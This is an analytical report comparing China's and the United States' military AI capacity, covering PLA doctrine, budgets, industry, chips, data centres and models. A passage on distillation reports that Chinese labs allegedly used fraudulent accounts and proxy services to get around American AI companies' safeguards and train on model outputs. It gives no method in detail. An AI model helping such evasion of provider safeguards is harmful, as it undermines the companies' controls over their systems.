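# China's military AI capacity compared with that of the United States

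## The Chinese military, its AI plans and the evidence about them

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answers to the Chinese Communist Party, whose official policy is to build artificial intelligence (AI) into the PLA's weapons, command posts, intelligence work and logistics. Analysts often describe China as the only country besides the United States with the industry to equip a large military this way. If they are right, the United States has one serious competitor in military AI, and any international rules on it depend mostly on those two governments.

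The description can mean several things, though. It can refer to industrial capacity, meaning factories, shipyards, drone makers and the money behind them. China may already be ahead on at least one measure of this. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports that a Washington defence consultancy found China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does. The description can also refer to AI capability, which depends on chips, data centres, models and the people who build them. Or it can refer to fielded military capability, meaning units that have working AI systems, have trained with them and would fight better because of them.

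Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. The US Department of War's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), gives an example. Chinese firms in 2024 were advertising unmanned systems with AI for navigation and coordination, but American analysts judged that they generally still needed a person to program fixed targets in advance, steer remotely or supply extensive inputs. China could clearly build the vehicles but had not yet developed most of the autonomy.

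### Who commands the PLA and who sets its technology policy

Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA. According to Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026), Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command". By October 2026, after a run of purges, the commission's only remaining members were Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also helps run the military's internal discipline body, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

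Under the commission stand four services (army, navy, air force and rocket force) and four supporting arms. The arms took their present form in April 2024. From 2016 until then a single Strategic Support Force had held the PLA's main space, cyber and communications organisations. China's leaders dissolved it and put three successors directly under the CMC:

- The Aerospace Force took over the space units.
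- The Cyberspace Force is responsible for cyber and electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance and psychological operations.
- The Information Support Force runs the PLA's information networks and provides communications to the whole force.

The fourth arm, the Joint Logistics Support Force, dates from 2016.

The Information Support Force grew out of a communications base, which rose from corps grade to deputy theater grade in the process, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force*. CGTN's *China calls Information Support Force 'brand-new strategic arm' of PLA* (2024) quotes a defence ministry spokesman calling it a "brand-new strategic arm". The ministry gave no real explanation for the change, as a writer in The Strategist, an Australian security journal, complained. Still, the change seems relevant to AI, because software that combines data from radars, satellites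 and ships needs a network to deliver the data, and one organisation under the CMC is now responsible for that network.

The same leadership sets technology policy. Five-year plans set the industrial priorities, and the CMC's Equipment Development Department plays a central part in weapons procurement. Military-civil fusion is the policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and capital. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of its main implementing body, the Central Commission for Integrated Civil-Military Development. On paper, he therefore heads the armed forces, the party that writes the economic plans, and the commission meant to connect them.

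### Intelligentization and the war the PLA expects to fight

PLA writers divide modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization means giving the force modern machines such as armoured vehicles, warships, aircraft and missiles. Informatization means linking those machines with sensors and data networks so that units can share information in real time. Intelligentization means using AI to automate operations and to help commanders decide. For example, an artillery battery is mechanized when it has self-propelled guns, and informatized when a data link gives it target coordinates from a drone. It becomes intelligentized when software finds the target in the drone's video and proposes which battery should fire.

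It is less clear how settled this idea is inside the PLA. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) treats a 2020 strategy textbook from China's National Defense University as the turning point, because the textbook presented intelligentized warfare as the dominant model of future conflict. Yet in 2021 the PLA had still not adopted a definition of the term or a formal plan, according to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*. The Department of War found that the PLA was still working out the theory, doctrine and operational concepts in 2024. The PLA seems to have agreed on intelligentization as a direction but not finished the doctrine for it.

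The doctrine that gives AI its job is older. PLA strategists think of a modern military as a system of connected parts, and they expect to win by making the enemy's system stop working, which does not require destroying most of its forces. Engstrom (2018), in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, gave the standard English-language account. Wuthnow, in *PLA Systems Attack*, draws on it to list the five systems that matter most:

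- command
- firepower strike
- information confrontation
- reconnaissance and intelligence
- support

Under this theory, an enemy whose operational system has failed "loses the will and ability to resist", provided that one's own system keeps running. According to The National Interest's *China Has Big Plans to Win the Next War It Fights*, the contest covers land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and even psychology, and victory requires dominance in all of them.

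Since 2021 PLA authors have written about a "core operational concept" that builds on this thinking, called multi-domain precision warfare. The Department of War places it between China's top-level military strategy, which is too general to carry out directly, and the regulations that govern training and operations. Under the concept, a network of sensors and communications gathers data from every domain, and big-data tools and AI quickly process it to identify weak points in the American operational system. A centralised command then brings together whatever forces can hit those points, from any service. Speed matters because a weak point, such as a relay aircraft on station or a ship refuelling, may exist for only an hour. Human staffs would struggle to sort that much information in time, so AI is supposed to do it.

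PLA authors' own writing is consistent with this. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND research institute, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. They concluded that the PLA wants AI mainly to improve its kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Chinese authors hoped to do this by building AI into each link of the chain, merging information across domains, getting multiple agents to work together, and moving data better. Official media also often discussed logistics.

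Wang and colleagues also found that many PLA decision-makers have begun to see the difficulties, and they warned that integration could create vulnerabilities for an adversary to exploit. This follows from the PLA's own doctrine. Under system destruction, its officers are supposed to look for the kind of target that a force creates when it fights through one shared network.

The PLA has not fought a war in decades, so its leaders rely on simulation. It runs computerised wargames to test plans, and the Department of War thinks it is almost certainly adding AI to them. It also keeps professional "blue forces" that imitate American equipment and tactics. The PLA rewrites its doctrine in generations; the current one began in November 2020 and the previous one in 1999. PLA leaders have complained that this leaves no room for rolling updates, which is a problem for AI because the technology changes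 from month to month.

### The official goals, from 2027 to 2049

China has published three dates for military modernization, which the Department of War quotes in translation:

- By 2027 the PLA should "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization".
- By 2035 it should "basically complete the modernization of national defense and the military".
- By 2049 China's armed forces should be "world-class".

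The CMC set the 2027 goal internally in late 2019, and the party announced it in October 2020. None of the three published goals includes a numerical target, for AI or anything else, so an outsider could not tell at the end of 2027 whether the PLA had met the 2027 goal. China has also kept significant requirements of that goal secret.

American officials infer what the 2027 goal means. The PLA ties that date to three "strategic capabilities": decisive victory, counterbalance, and deterrence and control. In the body of its report, the Department of War says that decisive victory "likely" requires a credible ability to win at acceptable cost, and that the PLA "probably" measures this against a war over Taiwan with American involvement. In the executive summary, which is the part people quote, the Department drops both qualifiers and states that China expects to be able to fight and win a war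 over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Even on this reading, the goal is to be able to fight by then, and nothing in the published goal commits China to starting a war.

The leadership has kept AI in its instructions since then. In its report to the 20th Party Congress in 2022, it told the country to study "informationized and intelligent warfare". At a meeting in July 2024, the party promised to reform defence science and industry to advance military-civil fusion, but gave no details or timetable.

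Xi gave the latest instruction at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, calling for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the PLA's network information system to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). He repeated the 2027 goals in the same speech but set no date for the intelligent system, and "gradually" suggests that it is not close. He also asked for rigorous, combat-oriented testing and better supervision of major projects, which suggests that he is not satisfied with either, though one speech is weak evidence of a particular failure.

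### What outsiders can know, and how

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that it is difficult to establish where either military stands on AI, and harder to compare them. The evidence on China comes from several kinds of source, each with its own slant.

Procurement notices are the closest thing to a public record of what the Chinese military buys. In a request for proposals, a military buyer describes what it wants; an award notice names the supplier that won the contract. Buyers write both for vendors, so they have little reason to exaggerate. But a request does not show that anyone built the product, and an award does not show that the product works or that a unit has it. A count of notices probably misses secret work, because the PLA has good reason to keep its most sensitive purchases off public websites. Reading the requests as an inventory leads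 to the opposite error, crediting the PLA with equipment it only requested.

State media are the best record of what the leadership wants officials and foreigners to hear. They are reliable on the wording of instructions and on who attended meetings. They are nearly useless for judging whether a weapon works, because their editors' job is to show success. For the same reason, admissions of problems, such as Xi's repeated references to corruption in the military, deserve more weight than praise.

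Officers and engineers writing in PLA journals are more candid. CSET used 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 to catalogue the obstacles that Chinese defence experts saw in their own programmes. These writers have interests too, and an engineer who complains of a shortage may be seeking funding. Some theorists are too optimistic, including one found by CSBA who expected Star Wars to "become a reality". Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, questioned such optimism in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). CSET's sample ends in 2022, just as large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were coming into wide use, so it is a better guide to lasting problems such as organisation than to the current state of Chinese software.

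Congress has required the Pentagon's annual report on China's military for 25 years. The Pentagon can draw on classified intelligence that no outside scholar sees, and it grades its confidence with words like "probably" and "almost certainly". It does not show the underlying evidence, so readers cannot check those grades. The 2025 edition came out on 23 December 2025 and concentrates on new developments, leaving out much of the background in earlier editions, as Erickson noted in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). Most of its data stop at the end of 2024, which is a long time ago for AI. The report found that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but both countries have since replaced the models it describes.

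The department that writes the report also asks Congress for money to meet the threat it describes, which gives it a reason to describe a large one. Diplomacy can give it a reason to play the threat down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the 2025 edition dropped the more alarmed language of recent years and stressed President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations. *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2025), published in the state-owned China Daily, mocked that edition for being both conciliatory and alarmed, and called it rushed and out of date. The article is hardly neutral, but the report's text supports the complaint about its mixed tone. The preface promises not to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China, and the executive summary a page later calls the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable".

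Some of the Department of War's figures are also hard to reconcile. It counts more than 359 Chinese surveillance satellites in January 2024, 67 launches during the year, and more than 500 satellites at the end of it. Different definitions may explain the gap, but the report does not give any. The department was fairly restrained about AI, judging that the AI features on show at China's main air show in 2024 were either aspirations or modest functions for narrow uses. That judgement is more credible because the department has a motive to exaggerate.

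A second source for Congress is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers data and AI technology among other subjects. The law requires the commission to monitor how trade with China affects American security and to recommend legislation, so it will tend to find problems that call for new laws.

Think-tank studies vary with their methods. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on interviews with military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air and on land. Few outsiders have had closer contact with the PLA, but most of the interviewees stayed anonymous, and many serve in forces that may one day fight it. They are also better placed to judge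 seamanship and flying than software, because a pilot who meets a Chinese fighter learns how its crew flies but very little about any algorithm its commander relies on.

Comparing the two militaries is also difficult because American failures are much easier to see. When the Pentagon gave its workforce a platform for commercial AI models in December 2025, the rollout drew mixed reviews and many questions from users, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. China has no independent defence press to report similar complaints about PLA systems.

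## How the two industrial bases compare in factories, ships, drones and money

China manufactures far more than the United States but spends far less on its military. Much of the disagreement over which country has the larger military-industrial base arises because some writers measure manufacturing and others measure military spending.

### Factories, robots and electricity

According to the World Bank, Chinese manufacturers added about $4.7 trillion of value in 2024 and American manufacturers about $2.9 trillion. Most of that output has nothing to do with weapons. A large manufacturing base matters most for cheap weapons that an army uses up in large numbers. A small attack drone consists of a frame, motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board, and factories that supply toy, phone and car makers can produce nearly all of those. A stealth fighter depends on a much narrower set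 of suppliers, which benefit little from a large consumer-goods industry.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024 and about 34,000 in American ones. Robots help a plant raise output without finding as many skilled workers, and a shortage of those workers often slows production when governments suddenly want more munitions.

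*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China's factories also help its AI. Chinese companies use cheap open-weight models in plants, warehouses and robots, which produces data that improve the next models. American export controls do little to stop this because they restrict advanced chips. The argument is plausible for industrial AI, but the data's military value is less clear, because data from welding car bodies would not teach a model to find a camouflaged missile launcher. The more likely military benefit is cheaper production.

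China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, against about 4,400 in the United States. Smelting aluminium, refining rare earths and running data centres take a lot of power, though assembling weapons takes little. Cheap power also partly makes up for less efficient chips, and some Chinese provinces have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, according to Luong.

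### Ships, batteries and commercial drones

The gap is widest in shipbuilding. Chinese yards build more than half of the world's merchant tonnage, and American yards build about 0.1 per cent. China could use its merchant yards' docks, steel suppliers and welders to repair damaged ships or build simple uncrewed vessels, but the yards couldn't easily switch to building destroyers, which need combat systems and specialised workers.

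Dollar figures don't show that China's shipbuilding industry is larger than that of the United States. China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), which built the aircraft carrier *Fujian*, earned $13.1 billion from arms in 2025, according to *中国八家公司进入2025年全球百强军工企业* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). That year the United States allocated $23.8 billion to just two submarine programmes, the Columbia and Virginia classes (SIPRI, 2026). The comparison isn't like for like, because nuclear submarines are unusually expensive.

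China also makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, which power most small drones. American companies are trying to build an alternative source. Shephard Media's *Global Ordnance and Sparkz disclose plans for 500,000 US-made UAV batteries* describes a plan to make 500,000 batteries a year, with first deliveries in 2027. Russia and Ukraine each use millions of small drones, so that output would meet only a fraction of the demand in a similar war.

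The Chinese company DJI has roughly 70 per cent of the world market for commercial drones by most industry estimates, and no American company comes close. China's advantage is in parts as much as finished drones, since makers of motors, flight controllers and cameras can also sell to military customers. But civilian drones usually lack radios that resist jamming, and producing drones in large numbers doesn't make them autonomous. The Department of War found autonomy mostly missing from Chinese unmanned systems in 2024.

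### Military budgets

The United States, by contrast, leads in military spending. SIPRI estimates that it spent $954 billion on its military in 2025 and China spent $336 billion. American spending was 2.8 times China's, down from 3.2 times in 2024. About half of that narrowing came from a 7.5 per cent fall in American spending, mainly because the United States sharply cut military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending. The change in the ratio therefore overstates how much the Chinese military gained on American forces.

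China's official 2025 military budget is lower, at about $246.5 billion, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. That budget leaves out items such as some military research, parts of the space programme and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London estimates $341 billion, close to SIPRI's figure. The Pentagon thinks real spending may be 32 to 63 per cent above the official budget, or $325 billion to $402 billion.

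China also has more room to increase its military spending. It spends about 1.7 per cent of its GDP on the military, compared with 3.1 per cent for the United States. If China spent the same share as the United States, SIPRI's estimate of its military spending would rise to about $613 billion.

### Converting China's budget into American prices

All of these figures use market exchange rates, which can mislead because China pays its soldiers and shipyards in yuan, at Chinese prices, and a private or a tonne of steel plate often costs less there. A purchasing-power conversion estimates what the same people and goods would cost in the United States.

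Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, in *Estimating China’s Defense Spending* (2024), made one of the more careful attempts, using different conversion rates for different kinds of spending. They put China's 2024 spending at $471 billion, which CSIS calculates is about 1.4 times the level at market exchange rates. Applying that factor to SIPRI's 2025 estimate gives:

- At market rates, China spends $336 billion, or 35 per cent of the American $954 billion.
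- At 1.4 times that, China spends about $470 billion, or 49 per cent of the American total.

The American lead in military spending falls from 2.8 times to about 2.0 times. Other methods give a smaller lead. Newswav's *America’s Allies Now Outspend the US in Defense Purchasing Power* puts Chinese spending, adjusted for purchasing power, at $599 billion for 2025, which reduces the lead to 1.6 times. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university laboratory that does research for the American military, built its own index of military costs and estimated Chinese spending at about $500 billion for 2020, or 66 per cent of the American budget.

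Fravel and his co-authors put China at only 36 per cent of American spending, almost the same as the ratio at market exchange rates, because they adjusted the American figure as well as the Chinese one. In War on the Rocks, a defence journal, they argue that a comparison should include similar categories of spending for both countries, and on that basis they count about $1.3 trillion for the United States in 2024. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, so the choice of what to count as American defence spending matters about as much as the choice of exchange rate, though it gets less attention.

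None of these ratios is the true one. The market exchange rate understates what China gets for its spending on wages, construction and other things it buys at home. APL also questions whether a market rate can price goods that state-owned companies make in a centralised economy. Purchasing-power conversions can overstate what China gets. They also rely on prices from other parts of the economy, because Beijing doesn't publish detailed prices for military goods. *China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) points out that some technology costs China more than it costs the United States, because of trade barriers or because China has to pay to learn how to make it. Advanced AI chips are a likely example. For AI-equipped forces in particular, a single conversion factor probably makes the expensive electronics look cheaper than they are.

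Neither method measures what the two countries already own, either. American forces still use ships, aircraft and bases that earlier budgets paid for.

The consultancy finding that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment doesn't contradict SIPRI's totals, because it covers only one part of military spending. According to CSIS, equipment made up 42.4 per cent of the spending China reported to the United Nations for 2024, the highest share on record. The American total may rise sharply. Washington plans to spend nearly $1.09 trillion on defence in fiscal year 2026, and the Trump administration has requested $1.54 trillion for 2027, which Congress had not appropriated when CSIS wrote.

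### Arms companies' revenue

American companies also earn much more from weapons than Chinese companies. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026) ranks the world's 100 largest arms companies. The 38 American firms on the list earned $352 billion from arms in 2025, while the eight Chinese firms earned $98 billion. The largest Chinese firm, the aircraft maker AVIC, earned $21.2 billion, and the electronics group CETC earned $20.3 billion. The American company Lockheed Martin earned $68.2 billion.

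Chinese companies' total defence revenue rose 3.2 per cent in 2025 after falling 10 per cent the year before, according to VnExpress' *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch 'đả hổ'* (2026). SIPRI links the recovery to purchasing returning to normal after anti-corruption reviews of contracts. NORINCO, which makes land weapons, grew fastest, by 7.7 per cent. Only the engine maker AECC shrank, and it blamed late deliveries and unstable demand.

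These figures are rough. The trade publication Defense News credits AVIC with $32.2 billion of defence revenue in its 2025 ranking, about 50% more than SIPRI does. The Defense News figure is reported in *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita about an IISS analysis. IISS found that four of seven big Chinese state arms makers had lost revenue, partly because the PLA had forced prices down. If so, lower revenue doesn't necessarily mean fewer weapons, because the PLA could be buying the same number for less.

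American firms clearly lead in one part of the ranking that bears directly on AI. The two fastest-growing companies were Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. Their arms revenue rose 115 and 67 per cent respectively, and both entered the top 100 for the first time, according to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026). Their growth shows that the Pentagon and other customers are paying for AI on a large scale. The ranking is less informative about China, where a supplier can sell AI to the PLA and still be far too small to appear in it.

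### What each country needs from the other

American weapons makers depend on China most for rare earths, the metals used in strong permanent magnets. These magnets are used in drone motors, in the mechanisms that move the fins on guided missiles, and in many sensors. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined about 91 per cent and made about 94 per cent of the magnets. Mines are easier to replace than refineries and magnet plants, which take years to build and need customers willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

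China's government has used this position:

- In December 2024 it banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users, and of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States altogether.
- In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.
- In October 2025 it announced much wider rules, under which foreign military users would generally get no licence.
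- In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military.

After Trump and Xi met in late October 2025, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the three-metal ban until 27 November 2026. It kept the April licence requirements and the ban on sales to American military users.

China's restrictions on critical minerals also affect American allies. Thales of France and Rheinmetall of Germany have warned of higher costs as they rebuild their supply chains in response, according to SpaceWar. Higher costs are a smaller problem than a halt in production. Weapons makers use far fewer magnets than the civilian economy, so a stockpile could protect existing missile and aircraft lines for some time, but it would be harder to protect a plan to build hundreds of thousands of drones.

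The United States has also restricted drone parts. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, put foreign-made drones and their critical components on a list that blocks approval of new models, partly to create demand for American suppliers. Until there are enough of those suppliers, the rule also makes it harder to build drones cheaply in the United States.

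China depends on foreign suppliers for fewer things than the United States does, but spending money will take longer to fix the problem. Chinese companies still need foreign chipmaking machines, as well as foreign engines and electronics for their airliners. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department suspended some licences for aircraft-engine technology, which put pressure on COMAC, the state company that makes the C919 airliner. The C919's engines come from a joint venture of GE Aerospace and France's Safran. The department lifted the suspension in July as part of a trade truce that also covered rare earths.

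In a report summarised in *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026), the US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Honeywell, GE Aerospace and Collins repeatedly obtained licences to transfer controlled technology for Chinese civil aircraft, in deals that involved military-linked organisations. The committee argues for tighter controls, but its summary does not show which PLA aircraft benefited, or by how much. The committee's most useful finding is that if the United States acted alone, allied companies would take over much of the business and China would still get many of the technologies, which partly weakens the case for tighter controls.

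Each government can hurt the other, and the 2025 truce suggests that both know it. China can disrupt a broad range of factories within weeks. The United States and its allies control fewer chokepoints, but one of them is engines, where Chinese engineers have spent decades trying to catch up and still have trouble delivering on time.

### Whether China is the only other country

The table uses SIPRI's figures for 2025, in billions of dollars at market exchange rates. Arms revenue covers only companies in the top 100.

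| | Military spending | Compared with China | Arms revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 954 | 2.8 times | 352 |
| European Union | about 450 | 1.3 times | less than 144 |
| China | 336 | – | 98 |
| Russia | 190 | 0.6 times | 45.5 |
| India | 92 | 0.3 times | less than 14 |
| Japan | 62 | 0.2 times | 17.7 |
| Israel | 48 | 0.1 times | less than 39 |
| South Korea | 48 | 0.1 times | 16.3 |

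SIPRI doesn't report a total for the European Union in these releases, so the spending figure here is European NATO's $559 billion minus British and Norwegian spending. The remaining differences in membership are small. The revenue ceiling is the European total without Britain's BAE Systems, but still includes some other non-EU firms. The ceilings for India and Israel are what remains of their regions' totals, and the true figures are lower. The Japanese and South Korean revenues come from Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026).

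On money, the word "only" is wrong if the EU counts as one actor. Its members together outspend China at market exchange rates, and their arms companies probably earn more. Their combined manufacturing output is also close to the American level. The EU has the industry to equip a large military with AI, but it has no single army or defence ministry, and its 27 governments buy many of their weapons separately.

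Russia comes closest among single states in military spending and, unlike China, has recent experience of making and using drones in a large war. SIPRI describes Moscow's shift towards buying cheaper weapons in large numbers. Russia reaches this level of spending only by devoting 7.5 per cent of its GDP to the military. Its civilian electronics industry is too small to replace the imported components it relies on, which it has to obtain by roundabout routes.

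Japan and South Korea are far behind in spending but not in industry. Their shipyards build most of the merchant tonnage not built in China, and Japanese factories installed more industrial robots in 2024 than American factories did. By these two measures, the United States would not qualify as a peer of China. Arms industry revenue rose 23 per cent in Japan and 18 per cent in South Korea in 2025. India has the people and a growing defence budget, but its arms companies earn less than a seventh of what China's do. Israel may be ahead of most of these countries in using AI in combat, but its economy is too small to equip a force on the scale of China's.

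China is the only country besides the United States that has a very large military budget, a complete range of arms makers and a large civilian technology industry.

Some analysts would object to comparing single states, since the United States wouldn't expect to fight or produce alone. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia together spent about $1.73 trillion on their militaries in 2025, more than five times SIPRI's estimate for China. Even if China's spending is worth $599 billion, the allied total is nearly three times as large, before any adjustment for lower prices in allied countries. Counting allies also fills the worst American gap, shipyard capacity, because South Korean and Japanese yards could build and repair ships.

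An alliance can't direct its members' factories the way one government can. American law generally forbids building the navy's ships in foreign yards unless the president grants an exception. Most of the European money pays for forces facing Russia, and no treaty obliges European governments to join a war over Taiwan. The allies nearest to China also spend much less. By CSIS's count, China spent more on defence in 2025 than the next 22 Indo-Pacific countries combined. The allied total is a fair measure of what these countries could produce in a long war they all joined, but it is a poor guide to what would be available in the first months of a war over Taiwan.

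## Chips, computing power and AI models

China's lead in manufacturing doesn't extend to the advanced chips that train and run AI models. The total capacity of those chips, usually called compute, limits how large a model a country can train and how many copies of it can work at once. Chinese companies produce far less compute than Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, and American export controls are a large part of the reason.

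### Chips and memory

Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC fabricates the processors, mostly in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. The American lead therefore depends on foreign factories. A war over Taiwan could cut off the most important ones, though chips already in American data centres would keep working. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, increasingly relies on Chinese suppliers, with SMIC fabricating its processors and CXMT supplying memory.

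The research group Epoch AI compared the two companies' products and output for 2026. It measures total compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would provide the same compute on paper.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per square millimetre, leading process | 113 million | 224 million |
| Calculations per second, leading chip (4-bit) | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
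| Memory bandwidth, leading chip | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute produced in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about a seventh as fast. The total computing power of the chips it makes is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

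Much of the gap in speed comes from fabrication. A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and American-led export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to use older machines and print some layers in several passes, which slows production and ruins more chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistors to remain about half as dense as TSMC's until 2030. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away, as Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee.

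Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower by this measure than the older 910C. It has about half the speed of an H100, while the 910C has about three-quarters. TSMC reportedly made the processors in many 910Cs. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, and it probably chose smaller processors because they are less likely to contain a defect.

Memory is an even tighter limit at the moment, according to Epoch AI, although Chan put fabrication first. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will have Chinese-made HBM. Half will use slower memory, which makes them better suited to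 processing a user's prompt than to generating the answer. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei is more competitive on cost and system size. If the 950 sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also plans to link 8,192 chips into one system, against 72 in an Nvidia rack, though distant chips in the Huawei system will exchange data more slowly. But Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete the training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

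### Data centres

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that four buildings could supply about 286 megawatts to computers. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were in the three buildings already running.

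Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 has kept growing, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in late November, which would reduce Horinger to about 5.5 per cent of its capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Inspectors might be able to use similar methods to count compute under an international agreement.

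The gap in total compute between the two countries is smaller than the gap between their largest sites. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times. Both ratios are well below the 25-fold gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, other Chinese companies make AI chips too, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

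### Models and training on rivals' outputs

American labs lead Chinese labs by six to nine months, according to Wang. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is also roughly the gap between the best Chinese open-weight models and the best American models, most of which are closed. Six months matters a lot when models improve this fast, but the gap is much smaller than one would expect from the difference in compute.

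Efficiency explains part of this. Chinese labs rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text, and on storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. American labs use these methods too, but Chan says they are more central to Chinese research because Chinese labs have less compute.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can be legitimate, but American companies accuse Chinese labs of doing it covertly and on a large scale. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai among the accused, and describes how fraudulent accounts and proxy services were used to get around American companies' safeguards.

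The importance of distillation is disputed. In a joint report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chan calls the campaigns serious but thinks they can improve a model only so far, and points to original techniques that Chinese labs have published. Both could be right, since a lab can invent a cheaper architecture and still train it on a rival's answers. But a lab that relied mainly on distillation would struggle to take the lead, and would suffer if American companies learned to block it. Distillation seems more useful to the PLA for coding and general reasoning than for targeting, because a commercial chatbot's answers contain little about how American ships appear on radar.

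Open weights give the PLA an advantage that model rankings don't measure. A unit can run an open-weight model on a closed military network without depending on the developer's servers. PLA buyers already seek DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models. The Pentagon can download the same models, but to use the best American ones, it must reach terms with the companies that own them.

### Which military uses need a lot of compute

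A drone that recognises vehicles in its own video runs a small model on a chip that draws from a few watts to a few tens of watts. Chinese factories can make such chips without EUV machines, and training the model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a leading language model. Chip shortages therefore probably don't explain why the Department of War found so little autonomy in Chinese unmanned systems in 2024. Poor training data, immature software or too little testing seem more likely explanations.

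Staff work needs more computing power, but still not much. A large open-weight model that summarises intelligence reports or drafts plans can run on a server with about eight data-centre chips. If the PLA put one such server in each of 1,000 headquarters, it would need 8,000 chips, or about 0.5 per cent of Huawei's 2026 production.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together (Somala and Bye, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). The PLA doesn't have to train its own, because it can adapt a model that a Chinese company has already trained. But it depends on those companies, so their shortage of compute delays the models it can use.

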